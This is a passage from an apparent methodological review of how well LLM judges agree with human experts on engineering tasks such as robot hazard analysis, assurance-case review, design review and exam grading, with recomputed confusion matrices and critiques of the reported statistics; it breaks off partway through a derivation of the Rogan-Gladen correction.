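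The researchers also gave two judges the reference for a different task. Gemini's alignment on hard tasks was 78.9% with either the wrong or the right reference, and 84.6% with none. They conclude that Gemini anchors on whatever reference it is given. However, the main results put Gemini at 82.2% with the right reference on what seem to be the same plans, and by that figure the wrong reference did lower its alignment. The test is easy to run and worth copying, because a judge whose scores barely change when it is given the wrong fault tree or state machine isn't using the reference properly.

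### The human check in AgentJudgeBench

The benchmark's human study mainly tested the scoring program. Annotators saw the program's scores for 120 hard tasks, one annotator per task, and marked whether they agreed with each score. They agreed with 445 of 480, or 92.7%. Agreement was lowest for parameters (82.5%), mostly because the program penalised extra parameters that the tool allows. The true rate of agreement may be lower, as in other studies that show people the score first.

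Verma and colleagues then replaced the 35 disputed scores with the annotators' corrections and measured the judges again. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest agreement with the humans, at 79.4%. QwQ-32B, which had ranked first when compared with the program, fell to third at 74.3%. They therefore recommend GPT-OSS-120B when agreement with people matters most.

The numbers behind that recommendation can't be right as described. Correcting 35 of 480 scores can change a judge's alignment by at most 7.3 points, even if every correction moves a score from one end of the scale to the other. Four of the six judges fell by more than that, with Gemini down 10.2 points and QwQ-32B down 8.6. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the human ranking isn't a good reason to choose one judge over another. The benchmark also has no matrix of judge scores against human scores, so it can't show whether its judges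 fail to give partial credit where people would.

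## Safety requirements and assurance cases, where no single answer is correct

The graders of the state machines had a reference solution for each problem, but for many safety documents no reference can be complete. One engineer might limit a household robot's speed when it carries hot soup past a running child, while another might want a lid on the bowl. Both can be right, so a judge has to decide whether an answer is good rather than whether it matches a reference, and experts often disagree about which answers are good.

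### Hazards for household robots

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write functional safety requirements, which state what a system must do to keep a hazard from causing harm. The system first identifies the risk factors in an instruction, such as a child and a delivery, and looks up their physical attributes in expert-written rules. A model then works out how the factors could combine to hurt someone. For example, a robot carrying hot soup makes an emergency stop to avoid a child, and the soup spills and scalds the child. A second stage turns the hazard into a requirement, using the robot's specifications and standards such as ISO 13482. In this example, the requirement limits how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

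The team compared these hazards with those from two simpler methods, a plain prompt and a prompt to reason step by step about the physics. Gemini 3 Pro scored the hazards from 1 to 10 on three criteria: physical realism, how rare or hidden the risk was, and how easily an engineer could derive a requirement from it. Three reviewers with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems then scored 108 hazards blind on the same criteria. These are the averages:

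| Criterion | Method | Judge | Reviewers | Judge minus reviewers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physical realism | Plain prompt | 8.88 | 6.97 | 1.91 |
| | Step by step | 8.84 | 7.34 | 1.50 |
| | ARGOS | 9.46 | 7.94 | 1.52 |
| Rare risks | Plain prompt | 6.24 | 6.43 | −0.19 |
| | Step by step | 6.66 | 5.29 | 1.37 |
| | ARGOS | 8.56 | 7.26 | 1.30 |
| Deriving requirements | Plain prompt | 7.21 | 6.49 | 0.72 |
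| | Step by step | 7.45 | 5.46 | 1.99 |
| | ARGOS | 8.91 | 7.34 | 1.57 |

Chen and colleagues say the judge scores about 1.5 points higher than the reviewers. The average difference is closer to 1.3, and the difference varies widely. The judge and the reviewers both rank ARGOS first on every criterion, so the main result holds. But they rank the two simpler methods in opposite orders on all three criteria. Chen and colleagues call this a minor fluctuation between close scores, although the reviewers' averages for the two methods were more than a point apart on two criteria.

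The reviewers marked down the step-by-step hazards as repetitive and generic, and called them "correct nonsense". For one delivery of hot water, the model described the risk of slipping six times. On rare risks, the judge gave the step-by-step hazards 6.66 and the reviewers gave them 5.29.

The judge doesn't always seem to give repetitive hazards higher scores, though. In the paper's main results, it ranked the two simpler methods in the same order as the reviewers did on all three criteria. Its scores on the 108 hazards also vary much less than those in the main results. For the realism of the step-by-step hazards, the standard deviation is 0.38, compared with 1.46 in the main results. Random sampling is unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the two sets of scores may come from different runs, or one set may consist of averages. Someone would have to repeat the comparison to settle whether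 the judge scores repetitive hazards higher.

The reviewers scored only the hazards, and Gemini alone graded the finished requirements, giving 7.97 to the full system and 7.38 to the plain prompt. This lead of 0.59 is weak evidence that the requirements are better, because on rare risks, how far Gemini scored above the reviewers differed by 1.56 points between the plain and step-by-step hazards. Chen and colleagues also don't report how well the three reviewers agreed with each other, so it is hard to say how unusual Gemini's scores are.

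### What an offset does to a pass mark

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it changes which scores reach a fixed pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 7. The nine pairs of averages above then give this matrix:

| Reviewers | Judge: 7 or more | Judge: below 7 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 or more | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Below 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Three of the judge's seven passes are false. Raising its pass mark to 8.5 removes two of them without losing any correct passes. The third is the realism of the plain-prompt hazards, where the judge was 1.91 points too generous. (The items here are averages, so the matrix illustrates the mechanism and doesn't estimate the judge's catch rate.)

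The judge's scores for individual hazards are harder to correct because they cover so little of the scale. Its realism scores for the plain-prompt hazards averaged 8.88 with a standard deviation of 0.53, so more than nine in ten must be above 7, whatever their distribution. The reviewers averaged 6.97 with a standard deviation of 2.40, so they probably scored about half of the same hazards below 7. Subtracting a constant from the judge's scores can't undo this compression. A higher cutoff might compensate for it if the judge ranks the hazards correctly, but the averages don't show whether it does.

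To build a confusion matrix of individual hazards, the experts first decide what score counts as acceptable. The evaluators then choose the judge's cutoff, which needn't equal the experts', on one set of hazards and count passes and fails on another. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a study of variety in generated text, set the judge's cutoff at 9 on each of three scores, and the resulting labels matched human labels with 80.9% accuracy. A higher cutoff catches more bad items but also rejects more good ones, so the matrix depends on the cutoff, and a paper that prints only one matrix should explain how the cutoff was chosen.

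Absolute scores also depend on the prompt. Gemini received hazards from all three methods together and had to compare them before scoring each one. A mediocre hazard may therefore score higher next to bad ones. This matters more for a pass mark than for a ranking.

### Judges as reviewers of safety arguments

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, secure or reliable enough for its intended use. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents it as a tree-like diagram. Goals are claims, strategies explain how smaller claims support a larger one, and solutions are the evidence. For example, one goal in the assurance case for a pump that gives patients painkillers is that the risk of overinfusion "is mitigated". Test results or a hazard analysis might support this claim.

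Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review assurance cases against the four criteria in the GSN standard:

- **Argument comprehension:** a reviewer can trace each claim to its evidence.
- **Well-formedness:** the diagram has no structural errors, such as circular arguments or unsupported claims.
- **Expressive sufficiency:** the wording is complete and unambiguous.
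- **Argument criticism and defeat:** the evidence is convincing enough to withstand challenges.

Each criterion was turned into step-by-step instructions built on predicates, which are short formulas with slots to fill. Issue(E, D) gives the label and text of a faulty element, Description(I(n), E, ID) explains issue number n, and Suggest(I(n), E, Sg) proposes a fix. Other predicates cover duplicate labels, structural errors and challenges to the argument. For the pump, DeepSeek-R1 listed the overinfusion goal, G3, as an issue, explained that the goal had no evidence and suggested adding pump tests.

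These predicates specify how to report a fault but not when an element is faulty, so two judges could follow them exactly and still reach different verdicts. But they tie each issue to a labelled element, which would make it easy to compare a judge's list with an expert's.

The models reviewed four cases against four criteria, using three prompts (a plain one, one with the steps, and one with the steps and a worked example). Five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews. The judges also rated each case from 1 (no changes needed) to 5 (totally flawed), and their average ratings ranged from 2.5 to 3.75.

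Fleiss' kappa among the four judges was between −0.16 and 0.15, and it was negative for 9 of the 12 combinations of prompt and criterion. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models interpret quality quite differently. But kappa could also be this low if the models differed only in how harshly they scored, and DeepSeek-R1 was usually the harshest of the four. If three judges gave every case a 3 and the fourth gave every case a 4, kappa would be −0.33. Fleiss' kappa also treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 1 and a 5.

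No expert rated the assurance cases on the same scale, so there is no matrix of judge and human ratings. Instead, two assessors worked out guidelines for grading the reviews, and one of them, a co-author, graded all 960. This table shows the average grades for the prompt with a worked example, where 1 is best and 5 is worst, with the plain prompt for comparison:

| Judge | Informative | Coherent | Useful | All three | All three, plain prompt |
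|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

All four judges were better at explaining an issue than at raising issues worth fixing. The steps helped a good deal, partly because they require a description and a suggestion for each issue. Yu and colleagues recommend adding the worked example too, but it barely changed the overall average across the four models, which was 2.28 without it and 2.29 with it. Only one person did the grading, so small differences between models or prompts don't mean much.

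Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews. They cite a critical review from NASA, Graydon and Lehman's *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), as finding that more research is needed to determine whether language models are fit for such work. All four models are now well behind the best available, so the specific failures may be out of date.

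### Defects the judges found and missed

For some defects in an assurance case, there is a single correct answer. The pump case used the labels G3 to G7 more than once, and GPT-4.1 listed all five duplicates in one of its reviews. Across the study, the judges consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels but not all. They also identified ambiguous goals, inconsistencies and some unsupported goals, but missed others. With the plain prompt, every model except Gemini could spot elements that broke the standard's naming rules, but they sometimes stopped reporting these when given the detailed steps.

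The judges also reported defects that weren't there. Only one of the two pump goals labelled G3 lacks support, but Gemini reported that both do. Other reviews referred to elements that weren't in the diagram.

Defects such as duplicate labels are an easy way to test an LLM judge, although nobody needs a judge to find duplicate labels because software can find them all. Each element would be an item that is either sound or defective, but Yu and colleagues don't give the counts needed to build the confusion matrix.

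Whether other items count as defects depends on what the reviewer is supposed to grade. One assurance case, for an instant messaging server, shows some goals without support because the paper it came from had no room for the rest. A judge that flags these goals describes the diagram correctly, but the full argument probably supports them. The judges also flagged external documents that they hadn't received, which doesn't help an engineer who has them. Two experts could reasonably disagree about whether either kind of item is a defect.

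### Defeaters, where experts barely agree

The fourth criterion depends most on opinion, because it requires defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses two human reviewers' ratings of 172 defeaters written by GPT-4. The defeaters challenged two assurance cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage.

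The reviewers rated three parts of each defeater: what the flaw is, where it is and why it matters. A part scored 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater warned that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the cruise control's radar and machine-learning system. It scored 1 for a vague flaw, 0 for not naming a claim and 2 for its reasoning. Kappa between the reviewers was low throughout:

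| Part of the defeater | Cruise control (75 defeaters) | Large Hadron Collider (97 defeaters) |
|---|---:|---:|
| What | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The reviewers agreed on 42 of the 75 cruise-control rationales, about as many as expected by chance. One reviewer called 19 rationales generic and the other 24, but the totals imply that both gave that label to only five or six of the same ones. Either the rubric didn't define "generic" well enough or the reviewers knew different things about the system, and the kappa value doesn't show which.

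With so little agreement, the number of defective rationales depends mostly on how the evaluators combine the labels. If a defect is any score below 2, one reviewer found 20 and the other found 25. Both found the same defect in only 6 or 7 cases, while at least one found a defect in 38 or 39. *Tiny Moves* (2026), on refining scientific hypotheses, counted an error only if both experts flagged it independently. The paper calls this conservative, but in safety work it would label an item acceptable whenever only one expert noticed its defect, and a judge that caught the defect would be scored as giving a false fail.

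Rohlinger and colleagues tried to reduce the subjectivity with an automated rater built on BERT, an older language model, rather than an LLM judge. BERT turns each defeater into numbers, and classifiers trained mostly on defeaters that the reviewers agreed about then rate it. The team tested the rater on disputed defeaters and reports an average F1 of 0.84 and an improvement in kappa of roughly 40%.

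Neither the F1 nor the improvement in kappa shows that the automated rater works. The F1 seems to count a prediction as correct if it matches either reviewer, so when the reviewers split between 1 and 2, both scores count as correct. Giving every rationale a 2 would match at least one reviewer on 40 of the 42 disputed cruise-control defeaters (95%). The rater did nearly the same, giving a 2 to 40 of the 42. The improvement in kappa is measured from the agreement between the reviewers, which was as low as −0.50 because the test set consists of defeaters they disagreed about. The rater's kappas with the reviewers on "what" and "why" were between −0.09 and 0.34.

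### A reference label for divided experts

Part of the problem is that raters usually have to choose one label even when they think two are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters for every label that could reasonably apply.

Suppose that 40% of experts consider a defeater valid, 30% consider it invalid, and the other 30% think that either label is reasonable. If the last group has to choose and splits evenly, 55% of the votes will be for "valid". The same opinions can then serve as a reference in four ways:

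| Human reference | Result for this defeater | How to score the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Valid | Does its label match? |
| Distribution of single labels | 55% valid, 45% invalid | How close is its own distribution over repeated runs? |
| Labels that at least half the experts accept | Valid and invalid | Is its label one of them? |
| Share of experts who accept each label | 70% for valid, 60% for invalid | How close are its own shares over repeated runs? |

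The majority label is the simplest option and gives an ordinary confusion matrix, but it can change even when no expert's opinion does. If all the undecided experts had chosen "invalid" to be cautious, the majority would have switched to "invalid", by 60% to 40%. A judge whose assessment matched the experts' but that resolved the doubt differently would then be marked wrong. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single labels aren't enough to recover the experts' full opinions unless the instructions say how to resolve such doubts.

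Accepting several labels is fairer, but it also lets a judge score well by always giving a safe answer, as the defeater ratings show. Items with two acceptable labels should therefore have their own row in the matrix. *CoDefeater* (2024) takes a related approach to answers missing from the reference list. Two authors coded whether each generated defeater matched one on the list, and separately assessed whether new ones were reasonable.

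A distribution preserves more information and can still be entered in a matrix. If the judge passes the defeater in the example, the item adds 0.55 to the "valid" row and 0.45 to the "invalid" row. Even a judge that always chose the majority label would then have errors, so a judge's score needs to be compared with the best possible score, not with 100%. The method also needs more than two or three experts per item. It needs several runs of the judge as well, because *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges score the same material inconsistently.

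The choice of reference labels can change which judge looks best. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen using single labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using sets of acceptable labels. In an earlier version with eight models, the best judge of toxic comments ranked seventh on single labels.

The team simulated the human sets of acceptable labels rather than collecting them, which is a large caveat to these results. The simulation varied the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. Comparing distributions of single labels worked nearly as well until that probability reached 0.2 to 0.3, but measures such as kappa did worse even at lower probabilities. The tasks also involved judging qualities such as toxicity and fluency, not engineering work.

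The first recommendation, to put the rule for doubtful items in the rubric, is probably the most useful for assurance cases. The rubric could limit reviewers to the diagram in front of them, or add a "cannot tell" class for evidence they don't have. Where no such rule is possible, experts can mark all the labels they find acceptable. In the simulations, doing this for 100 items was enough to correct the single labels on the rest.

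A small study can also separate the items the experts agree on from those they don't. A judge has probably made a mistake if it contradicts unanimous experts, but disagreeing with one of two divided experts is only weak evidence of a mistake. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, three annotators labelled 299 items without seeing the judge's labels, and the judge's disagreements with the majority were concentrated on items that also divided the annotators. This pattern supports the judge more than a similar overall kappa would.

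After discussing their differences, the annotators there agreed on 91% to 97% of the items, depending on the pair. The cruise-control reviewers agreed on only 42 of 75 rationales. Five or six of those were defective, too few for a confusion matrix of the agreed items to reliably measure the share of defects a judge catches.

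## Specifications, test procedures and exam answers, where judges come close to human agreement

Judges agree with people much more closely when a rubric or a source text largely determines the answer. The closest match comes from *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design review. On 852 yes-or-no criteria, a single judge agreed with a human reviewer about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other.

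Large open-source projects such as Linux and Kubernetes discuss major changes in public before anyone writes the code. A contributor posts a design proposal, and the maintainers point out problems and agree on fixes. The benchmark gives an AI agent the original proposal and asks it to identify problems and suggest fixes. Judges then check the agent's answers against 1,726 criteria taken from the maintainers' discussions of 58 proposals.

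Each criterion covers one problem or one decision. For example, a Kubernetes proposal would let every application set a timeout for starting a group of processes together. One criterion asks whether the agent noticed that the proposal doesn't define when the timeout starts or what happens when it expires. Another asks whether it noticed that users would find the timeout hard to tune and could use it to hold on to resources. The benchmark's best agent raised the first problem but not the second, and the judges unanimously marked the first criterion as met and the second as unmet. If one criterion had covered both problems, the judges would have had to decide how much credit to give for finding only one.

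Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each judged every answer three times, giving nine verdicts per criterion. Two people, working blind, labelled 28 answers to 14 of the proposals.

| Comparison | Criteria | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer 1 and reviewer 2 | 852 | 89.6% | 0.75 |
| Single judge and a reviewer, on average | 852 | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| Majority of nine verdicts and reviewer 1 | 852 | 92.4% | 0.80 |
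| Majority of nine verdicts and reviewer 2 | 852 | 89.7% | 0.74 |
| Majority of nine verdicts and both reviewers, where they agree | 763 | 95.8% | 0.89 |

The 95% interval for the reviewers' agreement with each other is 87.4% to 91.9%, so the single judge's lead of 0.3 points means nothing.

### What the 95.8% leaves out

The paper has no confusion matrix, but it gives each side's acceptance rate and the direction of the disagreements, which is enough to rebuild one:

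| Human label | Majority: satisfied | Majority: not satisfied | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer 1: satisfied | 181 | 55 | 236 |
| Reviewer 1: not satisfied | 10 | 606 | 616 |
| Reviewer 2: satisfied | 189 | 86 | 275 |
| Reviewer 2: not satisfied | 2 | 575 | 577 |
| Both reviewers: satisfied | 179 | 32 | 211 |
| Both reviewers: not satisfied | 0 | 552 | 552 |
| Reviewers disagree | 12 | 77 | 89 |

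The 95.8% comes from the two rows where both reviewers gave the same label. It leaves out the 89 criteria that were hard enough for two people with the same rubric to reach opposite answers. A judge can agree with only one of the two reviewers on each of these, so including all 852 criteria lowers the majority's average agreement with the reviewers from 95.8% to 91.0%.

The 95.8% also has no human figure to compare it with. The 763 criteria were chosen because the reviewers agreed on them, which makes human agreement 100% by selection, so comparing 95.8% with 89.6% doesn't show that the judges agree better than the humans do.

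The smaller set is still useful for finding clear mistakes. The majority made 32, all false fails, on 15% of the criteria that both reviewers accepted. It made no false passes on the 552 that both rejected. It was also strict where the reviewers differed, matching the stricter reviewer on 77 of those 89 criteria.

Some of this strictness may come from the judges' instructions to give no credit for partial coverage and not to infer anything an answer doesn't state. The reviewers had the same rubric and answers, but the paper doesn't mention whether they also had these rules. The strictness did limited harm to rankings. Each proposal in the human check had answers from two agents, and the majority ranked them in the same order as reviewer 1 on 12 of the 14 proposals and as reviewer 2 on 11.

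### What nine votes add

Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised agreement only slightly, from 91.3% to 92.4% with reviewer 1 and from 88.5% to 89.7% with reviewer 2. Voting can change the outcome only when the verdicts differ, and all nine were the same on 85.8% of criteria across the whole benchmark. It also cannot correct an error that most of the judges share.

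Since nearly all the errors are false fails, accepting a criterion with fewer than five votes might work better. The vote counts for the human-labelled criteria aren't in the paper, so this is only a suggestion.

The human check also didn't test whether the judges correctly identify answers that contradict what the maintainers decided, because the reviewers labelled criteria only as satisfied or not satisfied. The benchmark deducts points for these contradictions, which lowers agents' scores by 0.026 to 0.082 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1.

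### Switch manuals, where only kappa is known

In *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction*, Pan, Dadkhah and colleagues (2026) used Huawei's manuals for configuring Ethernet switches, which are closer to test procedures. The manuals contain a short plan and a detailed procedure with commands and expected outputs. GPT-5 extracted the plan, extracted the procedure and linked the steps of the two, to provide raw material for test cases. GPT-5 also judged each extraction by comparing it with the manual under seven rules per task, including that no step may be missing and that the text must be an exact copy.

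The team sampled 50 of the 208 suitable manuals, covering all 18 subject categories. Two of the authors independently graded every extraction by the same rules, with kappas of 0.90 to 0.96, and then resolved their disagreements. Kappa between the judge and the resolved labels was 0.80 for the plans, 0.76 for the links and 0.72 for the procedures.

The judge was usually too strict. It rejected links to procedure steps that were only indirectly related to the plan, while the authors accepted these links because the steps still helped to carry out or check the plan. It failed procedures over a missing space or an extra "run" in front of a command. It also reported copying errors that did not exist, such as missing asterisks, which a simple string comparison would have avoided. In the procedures, the judge overlooked only two real errors, both involving parameter settings that the extraction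 had turned into separate steps.

Pan and colleagues publish no matrix and no raw agreement, so the catch rate is unknown for all three tasks. For the procedures, an informed guess is possible. The judge reported 32 broken rules across the 50 manuals. If each rule received one label per manual, there were 350 labels, and only one matrix fits the 32 reports, the two overlooked errors and a kappa of 0.72:

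| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 316 | 12 | 328 |
| Wrong | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 318 | 32 | 350 |

The catch rate would then be 91%, but only 63% of the judge's fail verdicts would be correct. If the team calculated kappa on individual extracted entries instead, this matrix is wrong.

### A Linux exam, with and without the rubric

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLM judges on 1,200 short answers from an operating systems exam. Students answered with shell commands, and such questions often have several correct solutions. Three instructors graded every answer independently, and their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.948.

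The judges graded each answer twice, once with the instructors' rubric in the prompt and once without it. The rubric lists alternative solutions and the deduction for each common mistake. The level columns below show the intraclass correlation between judge and instructor scores when the prompt included the rubric. This measures how closely the judge and instructors agreed on the score differences between answers, and it ignores any constant difference between their scores.

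| Judge | Weighted kappa, no rubric | Weighted kappa, rubric | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.821 | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.767 | 0.845 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.820 |
| GLM 5 | 0.773 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.853 |

Supplying the rubric improved agreement more than switching models would have. It raised weighted kappa by 0.063 to 0.078, while the best and worst judges that had the rubric differed by 0.048. All four judges still agreed with the instructors less closely than the instructors agreed with each other. Gemini's average error was 0.10 points on questions worth 0.25 to 1.25 points, while the instructors differed from each other by an average of 0.028 points.

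The cause of the gain isn't entirely clear. According to the paper's text, the second prompt added both the rubric and the correct answer, but both prompts as printed include the correct answer. If the printed prompts are accurate, the gain came from the rubric.

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) found that the reference solution mattered far more to grading accuracy than the rubric. They removed parts of the prompt one at a time while Gemini's cheap Flash-Lite model graded a 35-point computer vision exam. Removing the grading guidelines or the breakdown of points changed the average error by at most 0.12 points, while removing the reference solution raised it by about 0.8 points. The best open-weight grader on that exam worked without the breakdown.

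A rubric can also make a judge's grading worse. When Habibullah and colleagues added a sentence forbidding partial credit for code that doesn't run correctly, two of the three open models tested gave at least 90% of students a zero. But the same exam also provides some of the best evidence in favour of LLM judges. Two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average, while Gemini 3 Flash differed from their average by 1.64 points. An average is easier to match than a single grader's marks, but three Gemini set-ups also beat a human grader in a paired test designed to be fairer.

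### Harder questions weren't harder to grade

The shell exam's questions had four levels, from displaying information (level 1) through basic file changes and pipelines to managing processes (level 4). In the table from Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues, no judge's agreement falls at every step up in level, with or without the rubric. With the rubric, the four judges average 0.870 at level 1 and between 0.853 and 0.856 at the other three. They conclude that agreement declines steadily as the level rises, which the table doesn't support, and recommend human review for levels 3 and 4.

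The students' marks did decline, from 64% at level 1 to 49% at level 4, so the levels seem to predict how hard a question is to answer rather than how hard it is to grade. Even the small advantage of level 1 may come from a few questions, as the exam had only 16.

Only totals are available for the individual marks, so nobody can rebuild a confusion matrix or tell how often a judge gave full marks to a wrong answer. The totals do show that the judges marked down many answers the instructors considered perfect. The instructors gave full marks to about 557 answers and zero to about 350, while Gemini with the rubric gave full marks to 452 and zero to 327, so Gemini must have marked down at least about 105 of the instructors' perfect answers.

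One cause is that the judges saw each question on its own. If a student had created a file under a different name in an earlier question, a judge could mark that name as a mistake in a later question, while an instructor would recognise it. Including the earlier answers in the prompt might fix some of these errors, but nobody tested this.

### Failure explanations, where passing everything scores as well

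*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) seems to show that LLM judges are reliable on causes but not on style. GPT-5-mini wrote three explanations for each of eight software bugs. Twelve participants, mostly graduate students in computer science, passed or failed each of the 24 explanations on four criteria: whether it identified the problem, had a clear causal chain, suggested usable next steps and was brief enough. Each of three LLM judges labelled every explanation 12 times, giving 288 pairs of human and judge labels for each judge and criterion.

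On average, the judges matched the participants on 86% of labels for identifying the problem and 88% for next steps, but only 58% for brevity. The judges passed about 90% of the explanations on brevity, while the participants passed 58%. The paper concludes that judges are a reliable substitute for people on the causal and practical criteria.

The pass rates and accuracies determine every matrix. Each row here is a two-by-two table for one judge:

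| Criterion | Judge | Both pass | False fails | False passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Problem | GPT-5-mini | 230 | 32 | 21 | 5 | 81.6% | 0.06 |
| Problem | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 249 | 13 | 23 | 3 | 87.5% | 0.08 |
| Problem | Grok-4.1-fast | 254 | 8 | 22 | 4 | 89.6% | 0.16 |
| Brevity | GPT-5-mini | 145 | 23 | 96 | 24 | 58.7% | 0.07 |
| Brevity | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 149 | 19 | 104 | 16 | 57.3% | 0.02 |
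| Brevity | Grok-4.1-fast | 166 | 2 | 120 | 0 | 57.6% | −0.01 |

Participants passed 91.0% of the explanations on identifying the problem, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them more often than any of the three judges did. The same is true of the causal chain. On next steps, Grok passed everything and so matched this hypothetical judge. Only GPT-5-mini beat it on any criterion, by one label out of 288 on brevity. Kappa is close to zero for both criteria in the table, and the difference between 86% and 58% agreement mostly reflects how often participants passed the explanations.

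The low kappas don't show that the judges are bad at recognising causes either. The paper's consistency figures imply that no majority of participants failed any explanation on any of the three causal and practical criteria. The failing labels came from individuals with whom at least half the group disagreed, and a judge can hardly be expected to predict those labels. To test whether judges can recognise causes, the study would need explanations that people agree are wrong, perhaps made by attaching a plausible explanation to a different bug.

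Brevity is a better test because the participants were more divided, and the judges did poorly on it. The participants rated it the hardest criterion to label and weren't unanimous about any explanation. A judge that always gave the majority's label for an explanation would have matched 66.7% of the individual labels, about eight points more than the best of the three judges did.

Some indirect evidence supports the judges. DeepSeek repaired the bugs using explanations written from three types of debugging information, and 89% of repairs passed the test when the explanation scored in the top quarter, compared with 34% in the bottom quarter. But DeepSeek also wrote and scored those explanations, two of the six scoring criteria were simple automatic checks, and easy bugs are probably both easier to explain well and easier to repair.

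### Which explanations have been tested

Here are the four main studies side by side. The figures for *SLR-Eval* are for single judges:

| Study | What gets a label | Labels | Humans gave full credit | Kappa between humans | Kappa between judge and humans |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *SLR-Eval* | One problem or decision | 852 | 28% and 32% | 0.75 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Pan and colleagues | Probably one rule for one manual | Not stated | Not stated | 0.90–0.96 | 0.72–0.80 |
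| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | One exam answer | 1,200 | 46% | 0.95, weighted | 0.84–0.89, weighted |
| Porbeck and colleagues, problem | One explanation | 288 | 91% | Not stated | 0.06–0.16 |
| Porbeck and colleagues, brevity | One explanation | 288 | 58% | Not stated | −0.01–0.07 |

Atomic criteria, which each test one thing, are the most appealing explanation for the good results, but none of these studies tested it. *SLR-Eval* split 96 of its 1,709 draft criteria into smaller ones but didn't measure agreement before and after. A yes-or-no label isn't enough by itself, since the failure explanations had those too. It may matter more that a criterion in *SLR-Eval* names the fact to look for, while "brief enough" leaves the reader to decide what counts as brief. To test whether atomic criteria improve agreement, researchers could have judges and people grade the same answers twice,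 once with separate criteria and once with those criteria merged.

Giving judges **something to check against** has been partly tested, with mixed results. The reference solution helped Flash-Lite on the vision exam, but in the earlier study of tool-use plans, a reference helped some judges and made others worse. *SLR-Eval* gives its judges an unusually easy version of the task. They never see the design proposal, because the criterion already contains the answer, and they only have to decide whether the agent's text means the same thing.

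Direct tests of the structured rubric on the two exams showed a consistent gain on one and almost none on the other. The difference may be because the shell rubric listed the deduction for each common mistake, which a model can't guess from a correct answer.

**The number of classes** had only a small effect in *SLR-Eval*. When "contradicted" counted as a separate label, average agreement between the nine verdicts fell from 94.1% to 92.3% and their kappa from 0.84 to 0.82. These figures compare judges only with each other. The shell exam, marked in steps of 0.05, can't show whether more classes reduce agreement, because weighted and plain kappas aren't comparable.

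The effect of **prevalence** can be calculated without an experiment. Against reviewer 1, the majority in *SLR-Eval* had an acceptance rate of 77%, a catch rate of 98% and a kappa of 0.80. If 91% of the criteria had deserved a pass, as with the failure explanations, the same rates would give a kappa of 0.37. Prevalence therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the gap between the two studies.

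**Sample size** doesn't push kappa up or down, but a small sample can make a good result meaningless. Nguyen, Koe and colleagues (2026), in *Class Model Generation from Requirements using Large Language Models*, had two judges and two experts score eight UML class diagrams on five criteria. They counted a score of 4 or 5 as acceptable and accepted an item if either member of a pair did. The resulting kappa of 0.72 is as good as the one for the switch procedures. The paper prints all the scores, and they give this matrix:

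| Experts | Judges: acceptable | Judges: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptable | 35 | 1 | 36 |
| Unacceptable | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 4 | 40 |

All four items the experts rejected come from one diagram, for a pacemaker. If that diagram is excluded, the experts accept every remaining item and kappa is zero.

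## From judge verdicts to a reported score

Most readers see only a score such as "80% correct", which is the share of items the judge accepted. The judge's confusion matrix can be used to estimate the share that experts would have accepted. The calculation is simple, but its accuracy depends on how closely the items the experts labelled resemble the items used to compute the score.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

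Let θ be the true pass rate, a the judge's acceptance rate and c its catch rate. The judge passes a share a of the correct items, which make up θ of the total, and a share 1 − c of the wrong items, which make up 1 − θ. The judged pass rate p is therefore

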